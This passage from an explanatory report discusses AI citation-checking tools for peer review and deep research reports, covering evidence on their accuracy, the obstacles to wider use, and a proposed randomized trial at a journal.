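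Mocan and colleagues call wide use of such software in peer review "currently challenging, if not impossible", mostly for reasons that better models won't fix. Publishers would need permission to process each other's papers, someone would have to pay for the checks, and authors may not want their unpublished work sent to an outside AI company. Samsonau's tool avoids the last problem by running entirely on the user's computer, but someone still has to supply the cited papers.

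Eleven experienced reviewers tried the tool by Mocan and colleagues and found it useful. Most would recheck a "Not Supported" verdict themselves, and they were less willing to accept a "Supported" verdict without looking. Rechecking "Not Supported" verdicts on medical papers makes sense because, by the calculations above, many of them are wrong. Rechecking every "Supported" verdict would find few major errors in medical papers, but more in an AI report.

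Checking citations is easier for AI companies in one respect, because their systems have already retrieved the sources they cite. But Anthropic's CitationAgent is described as placing citations, which is different from checking them, and the company's description includes no measurement of the agent's effect on errors. Many citations in other companies' deep research reports still failed the *DeepTRACE* audit, whatever checks those companies used in August 2025.

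Zhu and colleagues come closest to measuring a benefit. In their experiment, a second agent checked finished reports and reduced the number of false conclusions, but the experiment used planted falsehoods and did not count misquotations. For journals, the only evidence so far is detection scores. Mocan and colleagues are still planning a trial with a journal or conference, and *How Are Citations Wrong?* did not test its models in real peer review.

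A journal could measure a checker's effect by running it on every accepted manuscript and showing the warnings to a random half of the authors. Auditors who did not know which authors had seen the warnings could then check the published articles. The journal could compare the two groups to learn whether authors correct the errors that software finds, and could count the false warnings in the articles whose authors had not seen them.
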